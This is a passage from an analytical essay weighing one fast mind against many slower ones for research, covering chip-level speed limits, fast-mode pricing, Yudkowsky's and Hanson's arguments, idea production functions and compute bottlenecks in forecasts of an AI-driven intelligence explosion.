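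To make tokens arrive sooner, the company has to divide the model between several chips, so that each has fewer parameters to read. The chips must then combine their results four times in every layer, which is 320 times per token for Llama 3 70B, an openly available model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. In a simple version of Erdil's model, the best number of chips is 26, which produce 234 tokens a second for one user, about ten times as fast as one chip would if the language model fitted on it. With 104 chips, the same equation gives only about 159 tokens a second, because the chips lose more time waiting to combine results than they save by each reading fewer parameters. Under Amdahl's law, by contrast, adding processors never slows a program down.

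The full version also accounts for how much data the connections can carry, and in it the highest speeds are very expensive. For Llama 3.1 405B, a larger model, a good compromise is eight chips serving 58 users at 61 tokens a second each, which costs $1.31 per million tokens. The fastest arrangement uses 48 chips to serve one user at 122 tokens a second. At the $2 per chip-hour that Erdil assumes, this costs about $219 per million tokens, or about 170 times as much for twice the speed. For DeepSeek-V3, which uses only some of its parameters for any one token, the fastest setting costs about 33 times as much as the compromise and is slightly less than twice as fast. The fastest settings are at the extreme ends of the curves, and a user who accepted a little less speed would pay far less.

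Better methods can improve the tradeoff between speed and cost. In speculative decoding, a small model quickly guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass and keeps those before the first one it rejects. This turns part of a serial task into a parallel one. Erdil calculates that if the large model accepts 80% of the guesses, Llama 3.1 405B goes from 35 to 71 tokens a second, and each token costs only 12% more.

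New chips have helped less. The maximum speed for Llama 3 70B rises only from 105 tokens a second on the V100 to 152 on the H100, two generations later. Larger models are also slower. In models that use all their parameters for every token, the minimum time per token grows roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model 100 times as large would have about a tenth of the maximum speed. If ems behaved similarly, an owner who used compute to enlarge one would give up some of the speed that the compute could otherwise provide.

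The owner of a single fast em would give up less than the 99% in the example of the chip with one user. Copies of a language model can share one reading of the parameters because these don't change while the model is in use, but an em's synapses change as it learns. Two copies of the same person would soon need separate data, so running 300 of them side by side would save much less. Communication between chips would still cause delays. Erdil assumes that a message takes about a microsecond to reach a neighbouring chip, which a kilo-em would experience as a millisecond. That is roughly as long as a signal takes to pass from one neuron to the next in a real brain, and messages between separate servers take longer.

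### The price of fast AI

Companies now sell speed directly. Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes a service that runs the same Claude model with up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second, at double the price per token for both of the following models. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $40 per million output tokens in fast mode, while Anthropic's *Pricing* lists $20 at standard speed. Claude Fable 5.2, the company's stronger model, costs $80 rather than $40.

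The cost per hour is more useful to a customer choosing between one fast copy and several ordinary ones. At the advertised maximum speed, a fast copy produces 2.5 times as many tokens as an ordinary one, at twice the price per token, so it costs as much per hour of writing as five ordinary copies. Those five would together write twice as much as the fast copy.

The premium was much higher at the start of 2026. When Anthropic introduced fast mode in February, it charged six times the normal price per token for a model 2.5 times as fast, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). One fast copy therefore cost as much per hour as 15 ordinary ones, and the same money bought only one-sixth as much output.

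OpenAI also charges less for slower service. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, fast mode doubles the price of that model's tokens, while the slower Batch and Flex services halve it. A token therefore costs four times as much in fast mode as in Batch or Flex. For the newer GPT-6.2 models, OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists discounts of 30% on eligible background requests that can take up to two hours and 40% on those that can take up to eight.

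Prices are only a rough guide to what speed costs the company, since they include a profit margin that may differ between services. They also reflect demand from customers who are waiting for an answer. Anthropic recommends fast mode for live debugging and other work where a person is waiting, and standard speed for long tasks the model does alone. A project racing to build superintelligence might value speed on those long tasks.

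Even so, the prices suggest that modest speedups are fairly cheap, and Erdil's calculations suggest that speedups near the maximum are very expensive. No company sells a service anywhere near 1,000 times faster than its standard one. If the LessWrong memo is right that connections between today's chips would limit an em to about five times human speed, the owner of 20 million chips could run 1,000 ems at human speed or about 200 at the maximum, but could not use all the chips to speed up a single em.

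## One fast mind or many slow ones on the same problem

If the hardware allows large speedups, its owner can give a hard problem to one fast mind or to many ordinary ones. Yudkowsky (2013) argues for the fast one in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, partly in response to Hanson's forecast of copied workers. He thought the forecast left out faster brains, larger brains and, above all, better-designed ones, and he expected each of these to matter far more than adding workers.

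### Yudkowsky's ranking

He starts from a programmers' saying that nine women can't have a baby in one month. Ten people working for ten years can often do things that a hundred people can't do in one year, so he expects extra time to be worth more than extra people.

He finds the same pattern in computers. A fast processor can imitate several slow ones by carrying out one step for each of them in turn. Several slow processors can't always imitate a fast one, because a step may need the result of the step before it, and then the other processors have to wait. Similarly, a processor split into ten parts that can exchange only a little data does no better than the original on any problem, and much worse on many.

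He applies this last point to the size of minds. Ten times as many researchers with brains a fifth of the size would probably be no improvement, he thinks, although they would have twice as many neurons in total. Making researchers' brains four times larger would probably help more than hiring four times as many researchers. He puts better design above everything else because no number of chimpanzees could match one human's intellectual work. His ranking is:

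quantity < (size, speed) < quality

He doesn't rank size and speed against each other.

The argument about processors does not fully carry over to minds. The hardware that runs a kilo-em could instead run 1,000 ordinary ems by giving each a thousandth of its time, if it had enough memory to hold them all. But it would then be running 1,000 minds rather than one. A kilo-em has one person's memory, skills and habits, so it can replace 1,000 colleagues only if it can learn all their jobs. Therefore, although fast hardware is at least as useful as slow hardware, one fast em may be less useful than many slow ones.

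Yudkowsky admits that he knows relatively little about the value of brain size. Brain volume in humans correlates at about 0.3 with general intelligence, but factors such as childhood nutrition could explain this. Human brains are about four times as large as those of chimpanzees, and he attributes most of the difference in ability to better algorithms. A brain 25% larger than average can't be enough for superintelligence, since some people already have brains that large. His best evidence for size is that our ancestors' brains kept growing while their algorithms improved, even though larger brains need much more energy. If extra neurons had been nearly useless, better algorithms would have let the brain shrink. This suggests that larger brains helped, but it doesn't show how much. He describes his comparison of researchers with larger brains to a larger number of researchers as "considerable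 handwaving".

Hanson replied to a draft, and Yudkowsky printed the reply in a footnote. Hanson wrote that leaving a factor out of a formal model doesn't mean he thinks it negligible, and that such models usually have to leave out something important. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought this omission made Hanson's growth forecasts too low. Both points seem right. If speed, size and design all help, a model without them will underestimate growth, but neither man could say by how much.

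### Discoveries that depend on earlier discoveries

Yudkowsky's longer argument for speed is about "serial causal depth", the number of events that can happen one after another. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, or the transistor before the discovery of electricity. He thinks people in the twenty-first century can do more than people in the eleventh mainly because there was time in between for a long series of discoveries that built on earlier ones.

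Human thought has little serial depth. Neurons fire around 100 times a second, so anything a person does in one second takes at most about 100 consecutive steps, however many billions of neurons take part. If people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, they would have made about a trillion remarks. A processor from 2013 carries out about 100 times as many consecutive operations in a day. One remark takes far more computation than one processor operation, so we can't use this comparison to estimate how much a faster mind would discover.

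Yudkowsky offers Intel as evidence that research is serial, since the company has not doubled its research staff to bring out new chips twice as fast. He infers that Intel expects its most valuable discoveries to depend on others it hasn't made yet. Shulman suggested to him that Intel may also be waiting for discoveries made elsewhere. Cost is another possible reason, since Intel was already spending about 17% of its sales on research. The example fits serial research, but it would also fit a company that could buy faster progress and found it too expensive.

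Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need, has a stricter definition. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) calls a problem parallel if a network of simple components can solve it in few layers. The number of components may grow as a power of the problem's size, but the number of layers may grow only as a power of its logarithm. All other problems are inherently serial. One example is predicting the state of a row of cells that repeatedly change according to the states of their neighbours. Under some rules, there is no general way to find the row's state after a thousand steps without working through the earlier steps.

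Liu and colleagues assume, as most complexity theorists do, that some problems computers can solve in reasonable time are inherently serial. They add that this definition concerns a problem's hardest cases, and that an approximate answer may be computable in parallel even if an exact one isn't. Nobody has shown that designing a better mind is inherently serial in this sense.

A problem can also look more serial than it is. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, studied a puzzle with two separate chains whose links are listed in random order. The solver must find which of two end points is on the same chain as a given starting point. In their simplified model, following the chain link by link always works, but a solver who stops before about half the chain's length does no better than chance. When they tested language models on the puzzle, taking a majority vote among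 many attempts that were too short didn't help.

But those attempts were isolated from each other. A team that shared its notes could solve the puzzle quickly. Each member would find where one link leads, use a colleague's answer to find where two links lead, then four, and so on. Ten rounds of doubling would cover a chain of 1,024 links. How much a problem favours one fast mind therefore depends partly on whether the group can find such a method and communicate well enough to use it.

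### A project of 1,000 person-years

Suppose a project needs 1,000 person-years of work, and 10% of it is strictly serial. The serial part takes 100 years at human speed, however many ems work on it. A thousand ems can finish the other 900 person-years in 0.9 years, so the whole project takes about 101 years. One kilo-em using the same hardware finishes it in one year. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to the researchers' work instead of the hardware that runs them.

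The table shows how the result changes with the serial share. The middle column uses the LessWrong memo's estimate that today's chips could run an em at most about five times human speed.

| Serial share of the work | 1,000 ems at human speed | 200 ems at five times human speed | One kilo-em |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 0.1% | 2 years | 1.2 years | 1 year |
| 1% | 11 years | 3 years | 1 year |
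| 10% | 101 years | 21 years | 1 year |

Even if only one person-year in 1,000 is serial, the large group takes twice as long as the fast mind.

The owner can switch between arrangements during the project, because Hanson expects ems to change speed by changing hardware. One em could do the serial part at a speedup of 1,000 in 0.1 years, and 1,000 copies could then do the parallel part in 0.9 years, which also adds up to one year. A real project would alternate between the two kinds of work many times, but as long as switching adds little overhead, the owner can use a fast em for the serial steps and many copies for the rest.

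Waiting for physical equipment takes one fast mind as long as it takes many slow ones. Yudkowsky's examples are particle physics and astronomy, where scientists already use every minute that the accelerators and telescopes can run. He writes that doubling the speed of astronomers would only make them more frustrated. Mathematics, at the other extreme, depends almost entirely on thinking. He argues that most fields are limited by thinking too, because their laboratories close at night while the researchers sleep.

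That argument works only for small speedups. A laboratory open eight hours a day could provide three times as much equipment time by staying open 24 hours, but researchers running at 1,000 times human speed would still spend most of their time waiting for results. Yudkowsky expects fast minds to respond by building faster instruments, but concedes that these take longer to make than a better algorithm. He doubts that hardware speed will be a key continuing factor in the growth of machine intelligence, and expects better algorithms to matter more.

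### Talking and copying

The calculation favours the group in one respect, because it assumes that its members never have to talk to each other. If every pair in a group of 1,000 people talked for one hour a year, each person would spend 999 hours talking, about half of a 2,000-hour working year.

Organisations avoid most of this by passing information through managers. If each manager has up to four subordinates, 999 links connect all 1,000 people, but a message between two people at the bottom may have to pass through ten links and may lose detail at each one. A single mind avoids these problems, although it would need to keep good notes in a project this long.

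Yudkowsky's main example of how badly groups can think is a 1999 internet chess game between Garry Kasparov and a "World Team". More than 50,000 people took part, coordinated by four young chess stars, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, which substantially weakens the evidence.

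Kasparov's win is some evidence for ranking quality above quantity, but not for ranking speed above quantity. He was much better at chess than most of his opponents, but he didn't think 1,000 times faster than they did.

With ems, the owner could enter 5,000 copies of the best player. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about AIs, which could have copied chess skill from one team member to the others, whereas humans have to educate each new expert from scratch. Suppose a field takes ten years to learn. A human group of 1,000 would spend 10,000 person-years on training, ten times as much as on the project itself. An em project could train one em in less than four days, at a speedup of 1,000, and then copy it. So part of Yudkowsky's case against large groups applies only to humans. He blames the poor returns from adding scientists mainly on how humans organise science.

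Copying is less useful for sharing what the ems learn during the project. Yudkowsky regrets that no member of the World Team could analyse a position, copy that state of mind to a hundred others to explore variations, and then combine their discoveries in one mind. Ems could make the copies, but if Hanson is right that diverged copies can't merge, the hundred ems would have to report their results in words.

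### Different people, different approaches

A thousand copies of one expert also start with the same knowledge and blind spots. In *Superintelligence 5*, Grace suggests that a fast mind can do anything at least as well as a comparable group. The one counterexample she can think of is that groups often contain people with different knowledge and approaches, but she doesn't count this as a general advantage of groups because a single fast system could use different approaches at different times.

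That may be hard for a human mind, because someone who has spent 20 years on one approach doesn't come to the next one fresh. Language models have a similar difficulty. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) found that a model explores less when it can see its earlier answers than when it makes independent attempts.

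The owner of a fast em could get around this by restoring it from a backup made before the first attempt, or by running different people in turn. Twenty specialists could each use the hardware for 50 years of their own time at a speedup of 1,000, and the whole series would take one calendar year. They would work as fast as a single kilo-em and have 20 different educations. The main drawback is that only one can run at a time, so a physicist who wants to question the biologist has to stop while the biologist answers.

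A single em could also learn all 20 specialities. At five years each, this would take a century of its own time, or about five weeks on the calendar. That is practical, but nobody knows whether one human memory could retain 20 professions well enough to practise them all.

Checking for errors depends even more on having different people. Suppose a reader misses a certain mistake one time in five. Three readers who miss mistakes independently will all miss this one 0.8% of the time, but three with the same blind spot will all miss it 20% of the time. Three copies of the author, or three readings by the same em, are probably closer to the second case. A thousand copies of one person would therefore have little advantage over a single kilo-em in finding that person's mistakes.

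A medium-sized group could get much of the benefit of both speed and diversity. Twenty different ems, each running at a speedup of 50, use as much hardware as one kilo-em. They would finish the example project in 2.9 years, compared with one year for the kilo-em and 101 for the large group. They form only 190 pairs, so they could all know each other's work. If a project needs people who think differently and can talk while they work, the extra 1.9 years seems acceptable.

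### How long one mind stays useful

The kilo-em in the example finishes in one calendar year but has to work for 1,000 years of its own time. Hanson expects an em to become too inflexible to compete well before that, after a few subjective centuries. On The Jim Rutt Show, he said a typical em would have to retire after roughly one subjective century. He attributes the decline to minds adapting more and more closely to particular conditions.

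At a million times human speed, a year of thinking takes about 31 seconds, so an em would finish a three-century career in just over two and a half hours and then have to retire. Yudkowsky calculates that minds at this speed would live through the period from the birth of Socrates to the death of Alan Turing in 20.9 hours. On Hanson's estimate, covering that period would take about eight such careers.

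No human has lived for even 150 years, so the evidence for this limit is indirect. Hanson relies on a more general claim, which he defends in *Why Does Software Rot?*, that systems that adapt to one context become harder to adapt to another. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire objected that Linux and the Apache web server are old and heavily patched, yet Linux is far more flexible than when it began.

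Hanson answered by distinguishing architecture from content. Content is whatever people can easily add or change without disturbing the rest of a system, and architecture is everything else. An old system can keep growing if its architecture suits the problem, but a sufficiently different approach requires starting again. If minds are similar, a kilo-em might spend many centuries extending a theory it already understands but have trouble when the field needs a new one. Research on better minds may well need several new theories, so this limit could matter. But a brain is very different from a web server, and "a few centuries" is a guess.

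Replacing the em regularly would delay the project only slightly. Suppose each em works for 100 subjective years, and every successor spends the first ten studying what the earlier ones did. The project then needs 11 ems in succession and takes 1.1 years instead of one. This assumes that a successor can learn what matters from notes and recordings. The project would take longer if the older em's most valuable knowledge was a feel for the problem that it couldn't put into words.

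### More thought or better thought

Speed lets a mind do more thinking in a day, but it may never produce thoughts that no human could have. Yudkowsky writes that "sped-up humans would not constitute superintelligences". Bostrom's category of speed superintelligence would include them if fast enough, so the two define "superintelligence" differently, but both distinguish thinking faster from thinking better.

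Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with people who can't learn linear algebra. If such a person were immortal and never got bored, he could simulate John von Neumann, Yudkowsky's standard example of a genius, by working through every step of a program by hand on an endless paper tape. The simulated von Neumann would understand linear algebra, but the person working through the steps still wouldn't.

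The opposite view is that human minds can already think about anything thinkable. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002), a "General Intelligence Theorem" says this, which explains why there are no superintelligences even though human-level minds run on fast computers. The idea resembles the fact that any general-purpose computer can imitate any other. Yudkowsky replies with the example of the paper tape, in which the person can imitate von Neumann without being able to think his thoughts. He admits that all the future technologies people can now imagine seem to be within human understanding, but doesn't consider this strong evidence. It does seem weak, because people would be unlikely to imagine a technology they couldn't understand.

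Imitation by hand would be far too slow, even as a way to get answers without understanding them. Suppose von Neumann's brain performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is Carlsmith's estimate for a human brain, and an em could do one operation by hand per second of its own time. An em running at a million times human speed would need about 32 calendar years to reproduce one second of von Neumann's thought. Running the simulation directly on a computer would be much faster.

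## How research speeds up as researchers are added

The example project of 1,000 person-years had a fixed amount of work in it, and its owner knew how much of that work was serial. A whole field of research is harder to plan, because nobody knows how much work the next discovery will take and two groups may spend years on the same one. Economists describe such a field with an idea production function, which relates the speed of progress to the number of researchers and to what they already know:

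dA/dt = θ × L^λ × A^φ

A is the level of technology, which in AI research could be how much a model achieves with a given amount of compute. dA/dt is how fast A rises, L is the number of researchers, and θ is a constant for how productive they are. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) takes the equation from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones.

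The exponent φ measures how existing knowledge affects further progress. If φ is 1, a fixed number of researchers improves the technology by the same percentage every year. If φ is below 1, that percentage shrinks over time because the easier discoveries have already been made.

The parallelisation exponent, λ, measures how much extra researchers help. With N times as many researchers, progress is N^λ times as fast. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the speed of progress, but if λ is 0.5, it raises the speed by only 41%. λ can be below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work and because some discoveries have to wait for others, which is Yudkowsky's point about serial causal depth.

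### More researchers or faster ones

Suppose everyone in a field starts to think, read and write a million times as fast. They make the same discoveries in the same order, and they duplicate the same work, but all of it takes a millionth of the time. A speedup of s therefore multiplies the whole equation:

dA/dt = s × θ × L^λ × A^φ

Suppose λ is 0.5 and the field has a century of work left at its present pace. With a million times as many researchers, it would progress 1,000 times as fast and finish in about five weeks. The present researchers, sped up a million times, would finish in under an hour if nothing else held them back. φ makes no difference to this comparison, because the field has to pass through the same levels of technology in both cases.

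An owner with fixed hardware has to choose between more ems and faster ems. Hardware that can run B ems at human speed can instead run N ems at B/N times human speed, and together they make progress B × N^(λ−1) times as fast as one human-speed em. Whenever λ is below 1, the rate of progress falls as N rises. For example, if λ is 0.5 and the hardware can run a million ems at human speed, those million ems progress 1,000 times as fast as one. A thousand ems at 1,000 times human speed progress about 32,000 times as fast, and a single em at a million times human speed progresses a million times as fast.

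Economists use the equation for fields with thousands of people. Taken literally, it implies that all the compute should go to one researcher, but there is little reason to trust it in that case, because one researcher would lack most of the skills found in a large field. The equation is better evidence for running a varied group of researchers as fast as possible than for running one researcher alone.

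### Evidence on λ

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) compared the number of researchers in several industries with the progress they made. It found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. As Cunningham and colleagues note, steady growth has generally needed ever more research effort, from agriculture to semiconductors.

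This could mean that ideas are getting harder to find (a low φ) or that researchers increasingly get in each other's way (a low λ). Historical data can't easily separate the two. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the training efficiency of computer-vision models doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling of the number of researchers. When growth is steady, this number equals λ / (1 − φ), so the estimate fits both a λ of 1 with a φ of 0.29 and a λ of 0.5 with a φ of 0.64. But a sudden millionfold increase in researchers would speed up progress a million times if λ is 1, and only 1,000 times if it is 0.5. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses data on recent AI progress, which also can't determine λ separately from other parameters.

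An experiment could separate λ from φ, because λ takes effect as soon as people join a field, whereas φ matters only as the technology improves. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give teams random amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers and the same compute.

We have better evidence on what kind of work large teams do. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, compared more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They scored a work as disruptive if later authors cited it without also citing the works it had built on. Small teams' work scored higher, and most of the difference appeared when the same people moved between smaller and larger teams. This counts against large teams if better minds require new theories rather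 than refinements of old ones. However, nobody assigned people to teams at random, and the scores measure how original a contribution is, not how soon it came. A million ems could also work in small teams.

Forecasters have therefore chosen λ largely by judgement. Davidson and Houlden, writing for the research organisation Forethought, use 0.6 and say they know of no good evidence for any value. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a post on the AI Futures Project's blog, Greenblatt and Lifland use about 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000 employees and 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000. Hanson says that where people have measured it, progress grows roughly with the square root of the number of researchers, which means a λ of about 0.5.

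With these values of λ, 1,000 times as many researchers would make progress between 8 and 126 times as fast. Making each researcher 1,000 times as fast would make progress 1,000 times as fast under all of them. The forecasters' disagreement about λ therefore affects how much more it helps to speed researchers up than to add more of them, but all their values imply that speeding them up helps more.

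### Waiting for experiments

The calculation so far leaves out the time researchers spend waiting for test results. Faster thinking doesn't shorten that wait, so Amdahl's law applies here too. If a third of the elapsed time is waiting, a tenfold increase in thinking speed makes the research 2.5 times as fast, a thousandfold increase makes it 2.99 times as fast, and no increase can make it more than three times as fast. Extra researchers can't get past this limit either, unless they have more equipment and can run more of the experiments at the same time.

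In AI research, the equipment is mostly computing hardware. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. A project with a fixed amount of compute has to divide it between automated researchers and their experiments, since a chip can't run both at once. Greenblatt and Lifland assume in their example that a company uses a fifth of its compute to run its automated researchers.

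Researchers with plenty of time to think, however, can reduce the share of time spent waiting for experiments by designing smaller ones, finding bugs before a run starts and skipping tests whose results they can predict. Most of the disagreement is about how much they can reduce it.

### How far thought can replace compute

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that keeps its costs down will raise its ratio of compute to staff by σ%. When σ is above 1, each input can largely stand in for the other. When it is below 1, they work more like bread and filling in a sandwich, and a large surplus of one is of little use. A common formula for total research effort is

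R = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is compute for experiments, L is thinking labour, and γ is the weight on compute. The table shows how a thousandfold increase in thinking labour affects research effort if compute stays fixed and the two inputs have equal weight. It uses a λ of 0.6 for extra researchers and no penalty for extra speed.

| σ | 1,000 times as many researchers | The same researchers, 1,000 times as fast | Most that unlimited thinking could achieve |
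|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.83 | 5.2 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 7.9 times | 32 times | no limit |
| 2.58 | 23 times | 330 times | no limit |

If compute is a severe bottleneck, it hardly matters whether the owner runs many researchers or fast ones, because both soon run out of useful experiments. But speed has a large advantage if thought can replace experiments.

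Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how the ratio of compute to staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed between 2014 and 2024, as computing got cheaper relative to wages. The companies bought so much more compute per employee that the simplest version of the analysis gives a σ of 2.58, which makes thought and compute good substitutes.

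Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. These experiments became more expensive as the models grew, but companies kept paying for them. This version gives a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra thought would achieve nothing without more experiments.

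The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, the headcounts include staff who do no research, and Whitfill and Wu took many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites. They also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much for research as for training in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. Whitfill and Wu concede that their estimate for this version could be badly wrong if that number did change. The 90% figure for OpenAI implies nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training, though the two sources may define the categories differently. A constant error in the assumed ratio would not affect the estimate of σ, but a change in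 the true ratio over the years would.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a moderate bottleneck, with ρ at −0.2 (the 0.83 row of the table). At that value, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times, though that would still allow a great deal of progress in a year. The article quotes Epoch AI's view that nobody has a good estimate of how strong the bottleneck is.

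Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that present research happens to be just below such a ceiling. They point out that the compute available to AI researchers grew more than ten-million-fold in the 12 years after AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012, and that compute and labour both remained useful throughout. This is a good argument against a fixed limit on raw compute, but a weaker one against a limit on the number of large experiments, since the largest models grew too. Davidson and Houlden themselves note that rising compute has not increased the number of experiments researchers can run at the scale of the best current models.

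So it matters whether researchers can learn from small models, which Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* treats as a central question in the debate. If a test at a thousandth of full size were as informative as a full-sized one, the same hardware could run 1,000 times as many useful experiments. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of innovations that help more at larger scales. Researchers might struggle to find such innovations by testing small models, however long they thought about the results.

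Researchers' own guesses vary too. According to Davidson and Houlden, AI researchers interviewed for AI 2027, a forecast by the AI Futures Project, expected to make 40% slower progress with a tenth of the compute. If progress is proportional to a power of compute, the exponent is about 0.22. For *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI asked its researchers, in separate questions, how much of their team's compute and how much of its headcount they would give up to keep their AI coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of compute and 40% of headcount. If these losses would be equally bad, and the exponents on compute and labour add up to 1, the exponent on compute is about 0.59.

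With these two exponents, a thousandfold speedup would make progress about 220 or 17 times as fast. Both estimates come from answers to hypothetical questions, and a ceiling could still appear after a much larger change. But they suggest that research would speed up a good deal before it ran short of experiments, though by much less than the thinking did.

Davidson and Houlden give compute and labour an exponent of 0.5 each in their formula for software progress. They consider AI that replaces each researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies that think 30 times as fast. The copies speed up progress 2.8 times and the faster thinking speeds it up 5.5 times, for a combined 15 times. By the same formula, 900 copies at ordinary speed would speed up progress 7.7 times, while thinking 900 times as fast without extra copies would speed it up 30 times, about four times as much.

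Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that better evidence will have to come from experiments, such as randomly assigning compute budgets to research teams.

### A million ems at a million times human speed

Hanson has answered an extreme version of the argument for fast researchers, which holds that once ems are cheap, someone could run a million excellent AI researchers at a million times human speed. If each is 100 times as good as an average researcher, and the field has so far had only 1,000 average researchers at a time, progress would be 100 billion times as fast. Three centuries of AI research would then take a tenth of a second.

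He replies that an em running a million times as fast costs at least a million times as much, so the plan needs the hardware of a trillion ordinary ems. The economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could pay for it. He is right about the plan as stated. At the LessWrong memo's 20,000 chips per em, the plan would take about a billion times as many chips as the world had at the end of 2025. But a much smaller project could be very fast. A thousand average researchers at a speedup of 1,000 need only the hardware of a million ordinary ems, and each would do three centuries of pure thinking in under four months.

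Hanson adds that the same method would speed up every other field that doesn't depend heavily on slow physical processes, so AI research would gain little relative to the rest of the economy. This is relevant to the claim he was defending, that the em era would last for many doublings of the economy, but it doesn't make superintelligence arrive later in calendar time. If every field ran 1,000 times as fast, AI research would still take a thousandth of the time. A single project could also speed up AI research alone by putting all its ems into it.

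He also thinks people overrate the differences between researchers. Some publish far more papers than others, but this is partly due to luck and choice of topic, and young copies of the stars might not repeat their success in a new field. This seems plausible, but it makes little difference to the result. If the million ems were only average researchers, the three centuries would take ten seconds instead of a tenth of a second.

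Tadepalli thinks quality matters more than such a multiplier suggests. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and Tadepalli finds this implausible. If he is right, an owner should care a great deal about whom to copy, even if a star's publication record exaggerates the star's ability.

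Hanson finally argues that neither doubling the number of AI researchers nor doubling their speed would come close to doubling useful innovation. But his evidence for a square root concerns the number of researchers, and λ doesn't apply to speed. The table starts from the original claim and applies several corrections to how long three centuries of research would take.

| Assumption about the million fast ems | Time needed |
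|---|---|
| Each is 100 times as good as an average researcher | 0.1 seconds |
| They are only average | 10 seconds |
| They are average, and progress grows with the square root of their number | 5 minutes |
| They are average, and the square root applies to their speed as well | 3.5 days |
| 1% of the original three centuries was unavoidable waiting for experiments | at least 3 years |

Diminishing returns to researchers can't keep such a large increase in thinking from cutting the em era short, even if Hanson is right about the square root and applies it generously. But a small amount of unavoidable waiting can prevent this.

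Hanson also argues that returns are low because most innovation doesn't come from formal research and because fields depend on each other. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* supports him for the economy as a whole, attributing about 10% of productivity growth to private research and development and 50% to capital deepening, which means giving workers more equipment. AI research also relies on outside help, and Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent AI progress came from using more compute. But they attribute the other half to better software, which fast researchers could work on without waiting for new chips.

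Hanson's starting figure now looks too long. He expected human-level ability to take two to four centuries at past rates of progress in a typical branch of AI, and longer in most branches. In OpenAI's measurements, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026.

### A company with a week instead of a year

Since nobody has seen research run 50 times as fast, Greenblatt and Lifland ask how much worse it would go if it ran 50 times slower. They compare three imaginary AI companies, each with a total of 10 million chip-years of compute to use over the time it operates.

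| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | one week | one year | 50 years |
| Employees | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of researchers | none above today's median | as today | all world-class |

Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. He argues that if cutting time, staff and quality slows progress that much, a similar increase should speed it up by a similar amount. AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as humans, so they experience 50 years in one. He expects it to make progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp.

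Greenblatt's guess already allows for a substantial compute bottleneck. Without it, a 50-fold increase in speed and a gain of about 3.2 from the extra staff would make research 160 times faster, before counting the staff's better quality. Davidson and Houlden's formula gives 23 for the same increase in speed and numbers. That is close to Greenblatt's figure, but both rely on judgement about how much compute matters.

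The comparison works only if gains and losses are roughly symmetrical, and Greenblatt and Lifland discuss several reasons why they might not be. A week is too short even to settle into a new task. Losing the few best researchers may hurt more than adding thousands of equally good ones would help. Similarly, a farm with a hundredth of its usual water would lose most of its wheat, but one with 100 times as much would gain very little.

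They answer with a thought experiment about aliens who are as slow as SlowCorp's staff but have as much compute as we do. To those aliens, today's human researchers would look like AutomatedCorp. The aliens would be wrong to argue that faster researchers would soon run out of useful experiments, so we shouldn't be confident when we make the same argument.

This shows that the present speed of human thought isn't special. It doesn't rule out a bottleneck at slightly higher speeds, just as extra water must stop helping the farm at some point. SlowCorp would also suffer because its staff would be using today's research methods, which were designed for people with more time, and AutomatedCorp would have no matching advantage. Greenblatt's 20 is therefore a reasonable guess at the gain, but the comparison with SlowCorp supports it only loosely.

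### A research problem for AI agents

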